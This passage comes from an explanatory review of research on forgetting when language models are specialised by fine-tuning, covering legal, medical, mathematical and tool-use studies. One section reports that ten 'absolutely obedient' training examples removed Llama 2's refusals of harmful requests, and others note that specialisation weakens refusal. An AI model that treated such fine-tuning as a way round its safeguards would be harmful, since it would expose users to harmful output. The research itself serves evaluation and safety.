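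Diao and colleagues tested the method on three models trained on 19,000 mathematics answers and one trained on medical questions. The general score averages MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronoun reference.

| Model and subject | Specialist score: before | Ordinary training | Entropy-adaptive | General score: before | Ordinary training | Entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
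| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |

The method reduced the general loss in all four cases, though GLM4-9B still lost 3.9 points. The 32-billion-weight model gives the most informative result, because it learned a lot of mathematics and lost only 1.1 general points. The two smaller Qwen models gained about 1 point in their specialist subjects, so they are a poor test of whether a model can learn much without forgetting. In mathematics, a gain of 1.1 points equals one more correct answer on one of the two 30-question competition papers in the average.

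The same experiments cast some doubt on KL divergence as a training target. Adding a penalty for divergence from the base model cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's loss in general performance from 4.6 points to 1.5. But for the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty increased that loss from 3.2 to 3.9 and lowered the mathematics score from 66.5 to 53.6.

Diao and colleagues consider confident conflicts the main cause of forgetting, because ignoring the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the general loss. But these tokens also cause the largest changes to the weights, so ignoring them makes the training steps smaller, much as a lower learning rate does. Some low-entropy tokens are worth learning from. When the researchers ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell to 65.6, below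 its score before training.

The method protects whatever the model is sure of, including its errors, and Diao and colleagues advise against using it to correct outdated facts. This is a particular drawback in medicine, where a revised treatment guideline would often conflict with what the model is confident about.

Conflicts may also depend on how well the example answers suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much broader in the Gemma model than in the Qwen model, which outperformed the reinforcement-trained models on a graduate-level science test. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that correct examples can cause forgetting when training also fits their style.

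### Whether smaller supervised steps close the difference

In the language-model experiments of *RL's Razor*, the lowest learning rate for supervised training was 1e-5, ten times the rate that preserved most general accuracy in the shopping and medical experiments. The supervised curves may therefore leave out the models that would have forgotten least. Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate when training a model on its own answers, which reduced both forgetting and learning, even after more passes through the data.

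Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, got better results by lowering the learning rate and batch size together. Smaller batches give the model more training steps in the same number of passes over the data. On a 97-question tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.03 points lower than with more aggressive settings, a difference of one question, but retained 9.27 points more on general tests. They also repeated the worst case in Chen and colleagues' table, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With gentler settings, supervised training matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss of general performance.

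Choosing settings only for their score in the specialist domain can make a model forget more of its general abilities. The settings that gave the best chemistry score raised it by 2.2 points over a more balanced choice, but lowered the score on general tests by a further 7.1 points. Checking all nine general abilities for every setting would take a lot of testing, but MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests were enough to select the same settings as the full set.

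In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of the answers' source more strictly. They trained a small Llama model to match a larger model's token probabilities on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The small model wrote the training answers in some runs, and the larger model wrote them in others. Whichever model wrote the answers, general scores changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 1e-5 and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5e-5. The experiment does not test learning from rewards, because every run used the larger model's token probabilities, but it does show that training on a model's own answers gives little protection when the learning rate is too high.

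They may still help on harder material. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with a form of self-distillation in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. The table shows results for the settings with the highest sum of specialist gain and general retention.

| Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: general loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: general loss |
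|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods perform about equally on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. When the loss of general ability was limited to 3 points, supervised training gained 7.3 points on the bar exam, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. In law, therefore, small supervised steps preserved general ability but gave up most of the specialist gain.

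## Legal and medical models tested on 28 general benchmarks

How much a model seems to have forgotten depends on which abilities are tested. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) specialised seven models in law and medicine and compared each with its base model on 28 general benchmarks. Besides knowledge and reasoning, the tests covered how long the models' answers were, which requests the models refused, and whether they kept to earlier instructions in a conversation. The researchers work at Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases and news, and at several European universities and institutes.

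### The training and the tests

Three of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen 3 family (4, 14 and 80 billion weights), two to Meta's Llama 3 family (8 and 70 billion) and two to Google's Gemma 3 family (4 and 12 billion). The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions and also used them as the baseline. A drop in accuracy therefore can't be mistaken for forgetting when it is really due to the specialised model missing instruction training that the baseline had, as might have happened in the bank's results.

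In supervised fine-tuning, each model trained for one pass on 60,000 examples, half from its new domain and half general. The legal examples covered case law, questions about documents, and summaries. The medical examples included flashcards, questions and answers, and a health-advice classification task. Other runs used preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. These runs used 126,000 examples, 40% of them from the domain.

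Thede and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into three groups, which helps distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that no longer uses it by default.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, factual grounding, robustness | Arithmetic problems in ten languages (MGSM) |
| What it does by default | Refusals, completeness, length and layout of answers | Harmful requests (HarmBench) |
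| How reliably it follows a protocol | Instructions, output formats, tools, conversations, long texts, citations | A follow-up request that builds on an earlier one (MT-Bench) |

### Relative change and its five bands

All results are relative changes from the base model's score, so a change of −16.4% means a retention of 83.6%. Thede and colleagues classify a fall of less than 1% as no forgetting, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and more than 20% as catastrophic.

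The band depends on both the starting score and the number of points lost. A 10-point fall is major for a model that started at 90 (−11%) and catastrophic for one that started at 40 (−25%). Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable. A low starting score can also make gains look large. On a medical test with four possible labels, fine-tuning raised the smallest Gemma model's accuracy by 350%, so its original accuracy was at most 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

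Changes in the smaller bands could also be due to chance for a single model on a single test. Many of the tests have about 500 questions. If training changes a tenth of the answers, the 95% interval is about 2.8 points either way, or 3.5% of a starting score of 80. The researchers ran each test three times, but this does not reduce the error. Averages over several models and tests are more reliable.

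### What a narrow check misses

After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.4% lower than its base on multilingual robustness, a measure that combines MGSM with questions about passages in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. It scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, so a developer who tested only knowledge and instruction following would have missed the drop.

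Supervised fine-tuning on legal data lowered multilingual scores by up to 29.4% in the Llama family but left the Gemma models largely unaffected. The models may have understood other languages less well, or they may have started replying in English, which could be marked wrong when the correct answer is a phrase from an Arabic passage. They still mostly followed explicit instructions to switch language, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

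A total score can also hide uneven losses within one benchmark. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned three general models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and reported the change in score on each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. The table gives the percentage change for seven subjects.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
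|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −12.0 | −9.8 | −9.3 |
| Chemistry | −5.4 | −6.4 | −0.6 |
| Physics | −5.7 | −5.2 | −0.5 |
| Law | −3.7 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics | −0.9 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
| Psychology | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| History | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

All three models lost the most accuracy in engineering, which is much closer to mathematics than history or psychology is. The reason may be that the LIMO solutions changed how the models carry out calculations, which matter far more in engineering questions than in history questions. Such a loss is easy to miss in the total score, because if the 14 subjects were equally large, a 12-point fall in one of them would lower the total by less than 1 point. Thede and colleagues used 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, or about 70 per subject, which is too few to detect most losses of this kind.

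Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict, before any training, which subjects' accuracy would change most. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal state into thousands of features, each usually tied to one concept. They put solved LIMO problems into the prompt and recorded which 100 features changed most. In the Qwen model, 57 of these were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. They then measured how strongly the features responded to solved examples from each subject. The strength of the response had a correlation above 0.7 with the size of the later change in accuracy. However, they calculated this correlation only for the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate it. The method also does not predict whether a score will rise or fall.

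### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than preference training did. With the amount of data, share of domain examples, learning rate and batch size matched, the average loss was 12.66% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.71% after preference training. In a smaller trial with three models, the average loss after reinforcement learning was about 4%.

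The preference-trained models forgot less even though they improved more, on average, on legal tasks. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, preference training in the main experiments raised scores by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, compared with 2.3% for supervised fine-tuning. For five of the seven, supervised fine-tuning changed the score by less than 2% in either direction. Public tests may not measure everything the models learned from the training data, but these results suggest that supervised fine-tuning reduced most of the models' general performance considerably while adding very little legal accuracy.

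The supervised runs used a learning rate of 1e-6, which had prevented most of the loss in the shopping and medical experiments. A low rate is evidently not always enough to prevent such losses. But the two sets of results are hard to compare, because the average of 12.66% includes changes in style that Lin and colleagues did not count as losses.

### Shorter answers and more refusals

The table shows some of the largest changes after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, as percentages averaged over the models in each family.

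| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Attempts to respond when the question is missing | Little change | −17.5 | −54.9 |
| Key points included in the answer | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Consistency over several turns | Not given | −16.6 | −10.2 |
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
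| Knowledge and skills | Little change | −4.3 | −11.3 |

The largest falls are mostly in style. Emoji use dropped more consistently than any other kind of formatting, which would probably not matter to most law firms. But if the average gives equal weight to the 19 abilities and habits that Thede and colleagues chart, length and formatting alone add about 4 points to the average loss for Llama and Gemma.

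Shorter answers are harmful when they leave out something the user needs. The Llama and Gemma models included 14% and 19% fewer of the key points in reference answers, so they left out at least some useful content.

The medical models also did worse within their own domain after supervised training on medical examples, at least as rated by a judge model. In blind comparisons of answers to patients' questions, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the base model's only 9% to 42% of the time, depending on the model. For models given only preference training, the range was 69% to 89%. The preference data came from the same kind of patient questions, which gave that method an advantage, and judge models may also favour longer answers.

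The fall in attempted answers is harder to interpret. Thede and colleagues created these prompts by cutting the last 100 tokens from long texts that ended with a question, which removed the question. They counted an attempt to respond as a success and a refusal as a failure. The best reply would point out that the question is missing, but a judge model could class that reply as an attempt or a refusal. A lawyer might prefer a model that declines to guess, so Gemma's fall of 54.9% could reflect a serious loss of helpfulness or mostly sensible caution.

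Weaker refusal of harmful requests is a clearer harm. Preference training caused smaller losses on average than the other method, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests by 7.1% in the Llama models and 1.1% in the Qwen models. A small average loss is therefore poor evidence that a specialised model is as safe as its base model.

Losing track of a conversation is also a problem, since a user who has said that a contract falls under New York law should not have to repeat it in the next message. The size of this loss is less certain, because a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the conversations. Thede and colleagues compared several judges and found that relative changes typically varied by only 1.1 points, but that check would not reveal a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for fuller answers. Scores for consistency over several turns also tended to fall together with length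 and formatting, as they would if the judges had such a bias.

### A robustness score without new sources

One of the abilities on the list is robustness to domain shift, which is scored as accuracy on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two public tests of everyday common sense from 2019. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, this score fell by 6.3% in the Llama models and 1.9% in the Gemma models. Despite its name, it does not directly test how well a legal model copes with unfamiliar text.

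These tests lie outside law, but so do school arithmetic and programming, which the same study counts as knowledge and skills. The study does not compare two sources of text for one task, as the entity tagger's tests did with filings, news and tweets. The drops in score on WinoGrande and HellaSwag are ordinary forgetting, and they do not show whether a model trained on case law can handle a tenancy agreement or a client's hurried email.

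The score for rephrased questions has a related problem, because it can fall even when a model is no more sensitive to wording than before. Thede and colleagues had another model reword questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, then compared the specialised model's accuracy on them with the base model's. If a model loses a tenth of its arithmetic ability, its score falls by about a tenth on both the original and the reworded problems. Greater sensitivity to wording would widen the gap between its scores on the two versions. Similarly, a general loss of arithmetic ability would lower MGSM scores in every language.

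### General training data caused just as much forgetting

As a control, Thede and colleagues repeated the training on the medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion weights) with Tülu 3, a public collection of general instruction and preference data. They matched the size of the legal training sets and kept the models, methods and settings the same. If legal content were the main cause of the losses in accuracy, the models trained on Tülu 3 should have lost much less.

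Neither general nor legal training data had an overall advantage, and the differences between them varied by model. General data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning than legal data did, but less on reworded questions. It also weakened the refusal of harmful requests more, but preserved more of the key points in answers.

The legal training set was half general data, so the first control compared training sets that were 50% and 0% legal. Thede and colleagues also trained on the legal half alone. Again, some abilities declined more than with the mixed set and others declined less. Across the three training sets, forgetting did not rise steadily with the share of legal data.

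Most other experiments in this field compare a specialised model with its base model and attribute the difference to the new domain. Without a control trained on general data, that difference also includes the effect of further training itself. The losses in accuracy after training on financial, medical or shopping data may come more from the learning rate, the training method and the style of the answers than from the subject.

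The control is limited because the legal data had the same general question-and-answer form as Tülu 3, and each model was trained on its dataset for only one pass. The subject of the training data may matter more when a model is trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of raw documents, as at the bank, or on a single narrow task such as FinQA.

The control also doesn't show what the legal and general data have in common that causes forgetting. Neither set consists of the models' own answers, so both may push a model towards unfamiliar wording. This would fit the evidence that training on fresh answers from the model itself often does less damage than training on answers from elsewhere. Training each model on its own correct answers to the legal questions would test this explanation. It would also show whether general data fails to protect a model's abilities because it is the wrong remedy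 or because other models and people wrote it. Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own answers when they added engineering and law questions to the LIMO training set, and the extra engineering examples substantially improved the model's engineering score.

### Merging and LoRA on legal data

Thede and colleagues then tested whether merging or LoRA could reduce the forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning on legal data. Both did, but they also limited the gain in legal accuracy. Giving the fine-tuned model more weight in the merge, or raising the LoRA rank, increased both legal accuracy and forgetting. Several merging methods showed the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that neither merging nor LoRA can separate what a model learns from what it forgets.

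The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from one model. Full fine-tuning had raised the LegalBench score by 9.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.2% and 1.5% for the medium-sized Qwen and Gemma models, so those two had almost no gain to lose. The LoRA learning rates, from 1e-6 to 1e-5, may also have been too low, as they probably were in the MedCalc experiments. A merge that loses a little legal accuracy can still be worthwhile if it recovers a lot of general ability.

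A later Thomson Reuters project got a better trade-off from merging. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe the company's own model for legal, tax and news work. They continued pretraining a general model on up to 200 billion tokens, split roughly equally between company documents, synthetic text based on those documents, and general text. They tried four learning rates and four amounts of text, merged each resulting model with the earlier model in different proportions, and gave all the merged models the same further training.

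Pretraining a model heavily and then keeping only a small share of that training in a merge gave better results than pretraining it lightly, on both legal and general tests. Lower learning rates, shorter training and LoRA also reduced forgetting, but they reduced the specialist gain by about as much. The results appear only as standardised scores on a chart, so it is hard to express the advantage of merging in ordinary accuracy.

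The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Thede and colleagues measured most of their merged models straight after merging, while Chen and colleagues measured theirs after preference training and reinforcement learning, which could repair some of the damage left after merging. In one test by Thede and colleagues, preference training after a merge recovered part of the lost legal accuracy.

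### General scores for Thomson Reuters' own model

Thomson Reuters first published scores for its model, Thomson, in July 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Hron and Schwarz (2026) compared Thomson with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This comparison cannot reveal forgetting, because none of those models is Thomson's base. A month later, in *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) wrote that specialisation can damage general ability and that no remedy fully solves the problem. Kardos-Nyheim thought the clearest evidence that Thomson had avoided this damage was its score of 0.914 for following instructions, which was higher than the same rivals' scores.

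The company's technical report does include Qwen3.5-397B, the base model for the large version of Thomson. Researchers first altered that model's values, for example on political neutrality, to produce Snowdon, then gave Snowdon the specialist training that produced Thomson. Comparing Thomson with Snowdon therefore shows the effect of specialist training better than comparing it with Qwen3.5-397B.

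| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| IFEval | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| MGSM | 91.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 54.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| WritingBench | 77.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 33.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

Most of the general benchmark scores barely changed, while the average on legal tests rose from 73.3 for Qwen to 78.4 for Thomson. Chen and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding. The main drop, on Terminal-Bench, was about five of its 89 tasks. It had already appeared in Snowdon, so the legal training probably did not cause it.

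The score for following instructions is weaker evidence than Kardos-Nyheim suggests. It averages two tests, IFEval and FollowBench, and rose from 85.6 for Qwen to 91.4 for Thomson. On IFEval alone, Thomson scored 1.5 points below Qwen and 2.5 below Snowdon. If the average gives both tests equal weight, the FollowBench score must have risen by about 13 points. A judge model scored FollowBench, and the test examples came from the set the developers had used to monitor the model during training, so the test data was not fully held out.

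The average over all general tests rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but about three quarters of that rise comes from tests on long texts, where the score went from 53.0 to 75.3. Snowdon had already reached 74.6 on these tests. Changing a model's values should not improve its reading of long texts by more than 20 points, and the smaller version of Thomson showed no similar gain. A problem with the original Qwen model's test is a likelier explanation. Without the long texts, the average rises only from 76.0 to 76.9. This still suggests that Thomson kept its general accuracy, but gives little support to the claim that legal training improved it.

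## Whether lost abilities are erased or only hidden

A fall in a specialised model's score does not show whether the model has lost the knowledge needed for the right answers or has only stopped using it. Hidden knowledge may return after a little further training, but a developer has to teach erased knowledge again, often without the original training data.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term spurious forgetting for abilities that seem lost but are only hidden, after noticing that a little training could restore some of them. Llama 2 7B Chat, a general model, refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model then brought the refusal rate back to about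 99%. This is weak evidence by itself, and weaker than the paper's main experiment, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would also pass a test made up entirely of harmful requests.

### Forgetting invented people

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. The second stage taught the model to answer questions but gave it no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people.

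Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage, which lasted 62,500 steps. To test whether the model still held the old facts, the researchers copied it at various points, trained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. A copy taken within the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and one taken at the end scored 96%.

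The retraining could not have supplied these answers. Learning that one invented person was born on 28 May 1952 does not help a model give another person's birthday, so a model without the facts would have scored close to zero on the second half. The retraining could restore the model's way of answering such questions. The recovery is more convincing because the 96% was scored more strictly, on whole answers, while the 10% was scored on only the first token of each answer.

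The recovery did take a lot of old data. With six questions per person, half of the old set is 300,000 questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore looked for ways to prevent the loss. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, apparently undoing it. Later steps changed the weights in different directions, especially in the lower layers, nearest the input. This suggested freezing those layers. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on the new people.

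| Training method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old questions | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight changes | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Seven lower layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| 20% of the old questions mixed in | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| 50% of the old questions mixed in | 80.6 | 99.9 |

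Freezing raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without using any old data, although the recovery test suggests that the model still held nearly all of the answers. With six layers frozen, Llama 2 complied with 1% of harmful requests after the obedience training, instead of nearly 100%. But freezing can hinder learning when the new material contains many new facts. When the researchers taught Llama 3 8B a series of corrected facts, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing a single layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised it to 70.9%. Training a model to absorb a company's documents is more like this second case, where freezing has to be light.

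### Why old answers disappear together

Zheng and colleagues showed that facts can survive a collapse in accuracy, but they did not show what hides those facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* examines this question with a similar set of invented people, divided into groups A and B. The researchers randomly split the possible answers to each question between the two groups, so that each group had, for instance, its own half of the cities. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, until it correctly answered every question about 2,000 people in each group. Then they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

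Recall of group A fell to 12% in about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, and then declined slowly. The recovery happened even though the training included no facts about group A. In a version of the network with MLP layers, which ordinary language models have, recall fell to 53%, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly with no sudden drop.

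At the lowest point of the collapse, the model still ranked the correct answer first within group A's half for 86% of the old facts. For example, when asked for the home town of someone from Boston, it would rank Boston above every other city in that half but below at least one city from the other half.

A much simpler network behaves in the same way and can be analysed exactly enough to explain it. It is an associative memory, which stores each fact as a link from a key (the person and the question) to a value (the answer). The key of fact *i* has a part common to all facts and a part of its own:

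keyᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

Here μ is the common direction, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the keys share. Facts stated in the same form, such as "The hometown of ... is ...", have keys that share a lot. The network turns a key into an internal representation, h = W₁ × key, and rescales h to a fixed length. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, W₂, to get a score for each possible answer.

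Training on a new fact changes W₁ and therefore moves the representations of old facts too. How far an old fact moves depends on the overlap between its key and the new one. The specific parts of two keys are almost at right angles when there are many dimensions, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. Adding up the effects of all the new facts gives:

rate of change of hₐ ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

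The error here is a vector, and moving a new fact's representation in the opposite direction would make that fact's answer more probable. The right-hand side does not depend on which old fact *a* is, so all the old representations move together, in proportion to what the keys share. This is the one-step interaction between two texts again, summed over many new facts. These facts push in the same direction because all their answers lie in one half of the vocabulary. If the answers were spread over both halves, the pushes would mostly cancel.

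Adding the same amount to the scores of a group of answers can hide the right answer without changing the ranking within any group. Suppose the cities a model can answer with are split into two halves. Boston, the right answer, scores 8, the next-best city in its half scores 5, and the best city in the other half scores 4. If the shift adds 5 to every city in the other half, the best of those cities now scores 9 and beats Boston. Boston is still at least 3 points ahead of every other city in its own half, so removing the shift would bring the right answer back.

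### How normalisation reverses the shift

Normalisation rescales h to a fixed length, which explains why training sometimes removes the shift by itself. As the common part of h grows, rescaling shrinks the part specific to each fact. If the specific part has a length of 1 and the shift adds a common part of length 3 at right angles to it, the total length is √10, or about 3.2. Rescaling h to a length of 1 then reduces the specific part to about 0.32.

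Early in training, this shrinkage is useful. The network has never seen the new people, so the specific parts of their representations point confidently to wrong answers, and shrinking them reduces the error. Once the network has learned the new people one by one, the specific parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in their way. Training then withdraws it. In symbols, with *s* for the length of the shift and σ for the length of the specific part:

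rate of change of *s* = (a positive factor) × (σ × γ_shared − *s* × γ_specific)

The two γ terms measure how much each part favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions. γ_shared starts positive but soon drops to about zero, because the common direction can select the right half of the vocabulary but not the right answer within it. γ_specific starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and the shift shrinks once γ_specific turns positive. Without normalisation, the second term disappears and nothing reduces the shift. In the simulations without normalisation, the old facts never returned.

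The erosion instead occurs because the specific parts of the keys still overlap slightly, at random, which makes each old fact drift in its own direction as well. Nothing reverses this drift, so this part of forgetting is a real loss. When the researchers blocked the common shift throughout training, they prevented the simple network's collapse, which is a temporary loss of access, but did not improve long-term retention. After 5,000 steps, the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block.

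Rehearsing some old facts had a similarly uneven effect. When every batch included 16 of the 128 old facts, the lowest recall of the other 112 during training rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. Mixing old data into training thus protects access to facts left out of the mixture much better than it protects the facts themselves.

### The same test in a pretrained language model

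The researchers checked the explanation directly in the transformer trained on invented people. They calculated the average change in the answer scores across the old facts and subtracted it from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point to anywhere between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, so some of the damage from large training steps may be hidden and reversible.

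They then used OLMo 2 1B, a general model with about 1 billion weights, trained on ordinary text. The old facts were 422 real ones, such as where a company has its headquarters. The model got 87% of them right at the start of the run. In one experiment the new facts were about invented people, and in the other they linked real products to their manufacturers.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although none of them appeared in the training data. For every fact gained, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had ranked some other continuation of the sentence higher still. Even a base model's score can therefore understate what it has learned.

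After that, recall of the old facts collapsed, as it had in the small networks. To test whether a common shift was the cause, the researchers removed the largest single direction from each weight matrix's total change since the start of training. This direction held about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled with and without this edit.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
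|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, so the largest direction was responsible for most of the collapse. The edit also removes much of what the model has just learned, so it is not a practical repair. But it does more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. The edited model recalled 66% of the new product facts and 79% of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 72% of the old facts at the point in training when it had learned as many new ones.

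With real products, the model never recovered the old facts through training alone. The researchers attribute this to product names, which give clues to the manufacturer, as a car's name suggests its maker. In their account, the common direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training does not remove it. Invented people's names give no such clue. This explanation needs more testing because the two sets of facts differ in other ways and the experiment used only one model.

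### What a domain corpus would have to look like

Knowledge can vanish and then return without retraining on old data only if four conditions hold. The network must normalise its representations, as every standard transformer does. The training examples must be similar in form, their answers must be concentrated among words that the old answers do not use, and the subject of an example must not help predict its answer.

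Small supervised fine-tuning sets often come close to meeting the middle two conditions. For example, Gemma3-4B may have fallen to chance on MMLU because it shifted towards FinQA's numerical answers, but this is a guess until someone removes the shift and repeats the test. The last condition is harder to meet in a real domain, because a drug's name often indicates its class and a bank's name its country. If it is not met, old knowledge would stay hidden, as it did with the real products, and more training would not bring it back.

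A corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, like the bank's, probably fails the conditions in another way, because its documents vary in form and use most of the ordinary vocabulary. That makes it closer to the experiment in which new answers came from both halves, so the theory would predict slow erosion instead of a sudden collapse.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long hidden knowledge lasts. They trained transformers on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that avoided half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules. But when those rules appeared in the text before a gap, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on two languages and then on only one of them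 behaved similarly.

The time until a model stopped using a rule was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until it could no longer interpret the rule was proportional to 1/η². The square would be expected if the weights moved randomly. After *t* random steps of size η, they are about η√t from where they started, so the number of steps needed to reach a given distance is proportional to 1/η².

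Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time needed to change the model's behaviour but quadruples the time before the underlying knowledge decays. This is another reason to use a low learning rate, besides those based on general benchmark scores. Luo and colleagues also found that the knowledge decayed faster with weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, and that pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss.

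### A theorem prover that stopped using tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a specialised model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers made it by training Qwen3-32B, a general model, on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the specialised model had almost entirely stopped calling tools, even when prompted to.

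They tried to restore the ability with 100 examples of a model searching a library of Lean theorems and then writing a proof. They tested the model on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where it reads descriptions of functions, such as one that looks up the weather, and has to call the right one with the right details. When no function suits the question, the model should make no call. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the figures for calls come from one of the benchmark's two main parts.

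| Model | Correct calls | Correctly makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, supervised version | 4.6 | 95.8 |
| After 100 Lean examples | 83.8 | 21.7 |
| After 1,000 Lean examples | 83.5 | 36.3 |
| After 18,000 Lean examples | 80.2 | 49.2 |

The model regained most of its function-calling accuracy with 100 examples, none of which involved weather services or databases. The average score across both parts of the benchmark was 85.7% for the base model, 5.4% for the prover and 78.4% after the repair. The repair also increased the number of university-level mathematics problems the model could prove in 32 attempts each, from 40 to 48 out of 186. Most of the successful proofs used a theorem the model had found by searching.

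The repair did not restore the model's ability to judge when to avoid using tools. Before the repair, the prover scored 95.8% on questions that needed no tool because it hardly ever called one. Afterwards it called tools far too readily, probably because all 100 examples included a call. Even with 18,000 examples, it still scored 31 points below the base model.

Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation had suppressed the model's ability to use tools without destroying it. They point out that 100 examples worked as well as 18,000, whereas a model learning a new skill should keep improving with more data. The skill also carried over to unrelated functions and to a different format. Merging the prover with its base model improved tool use but weakened proofs, and the merged models began to mention tools before they could call them properly.

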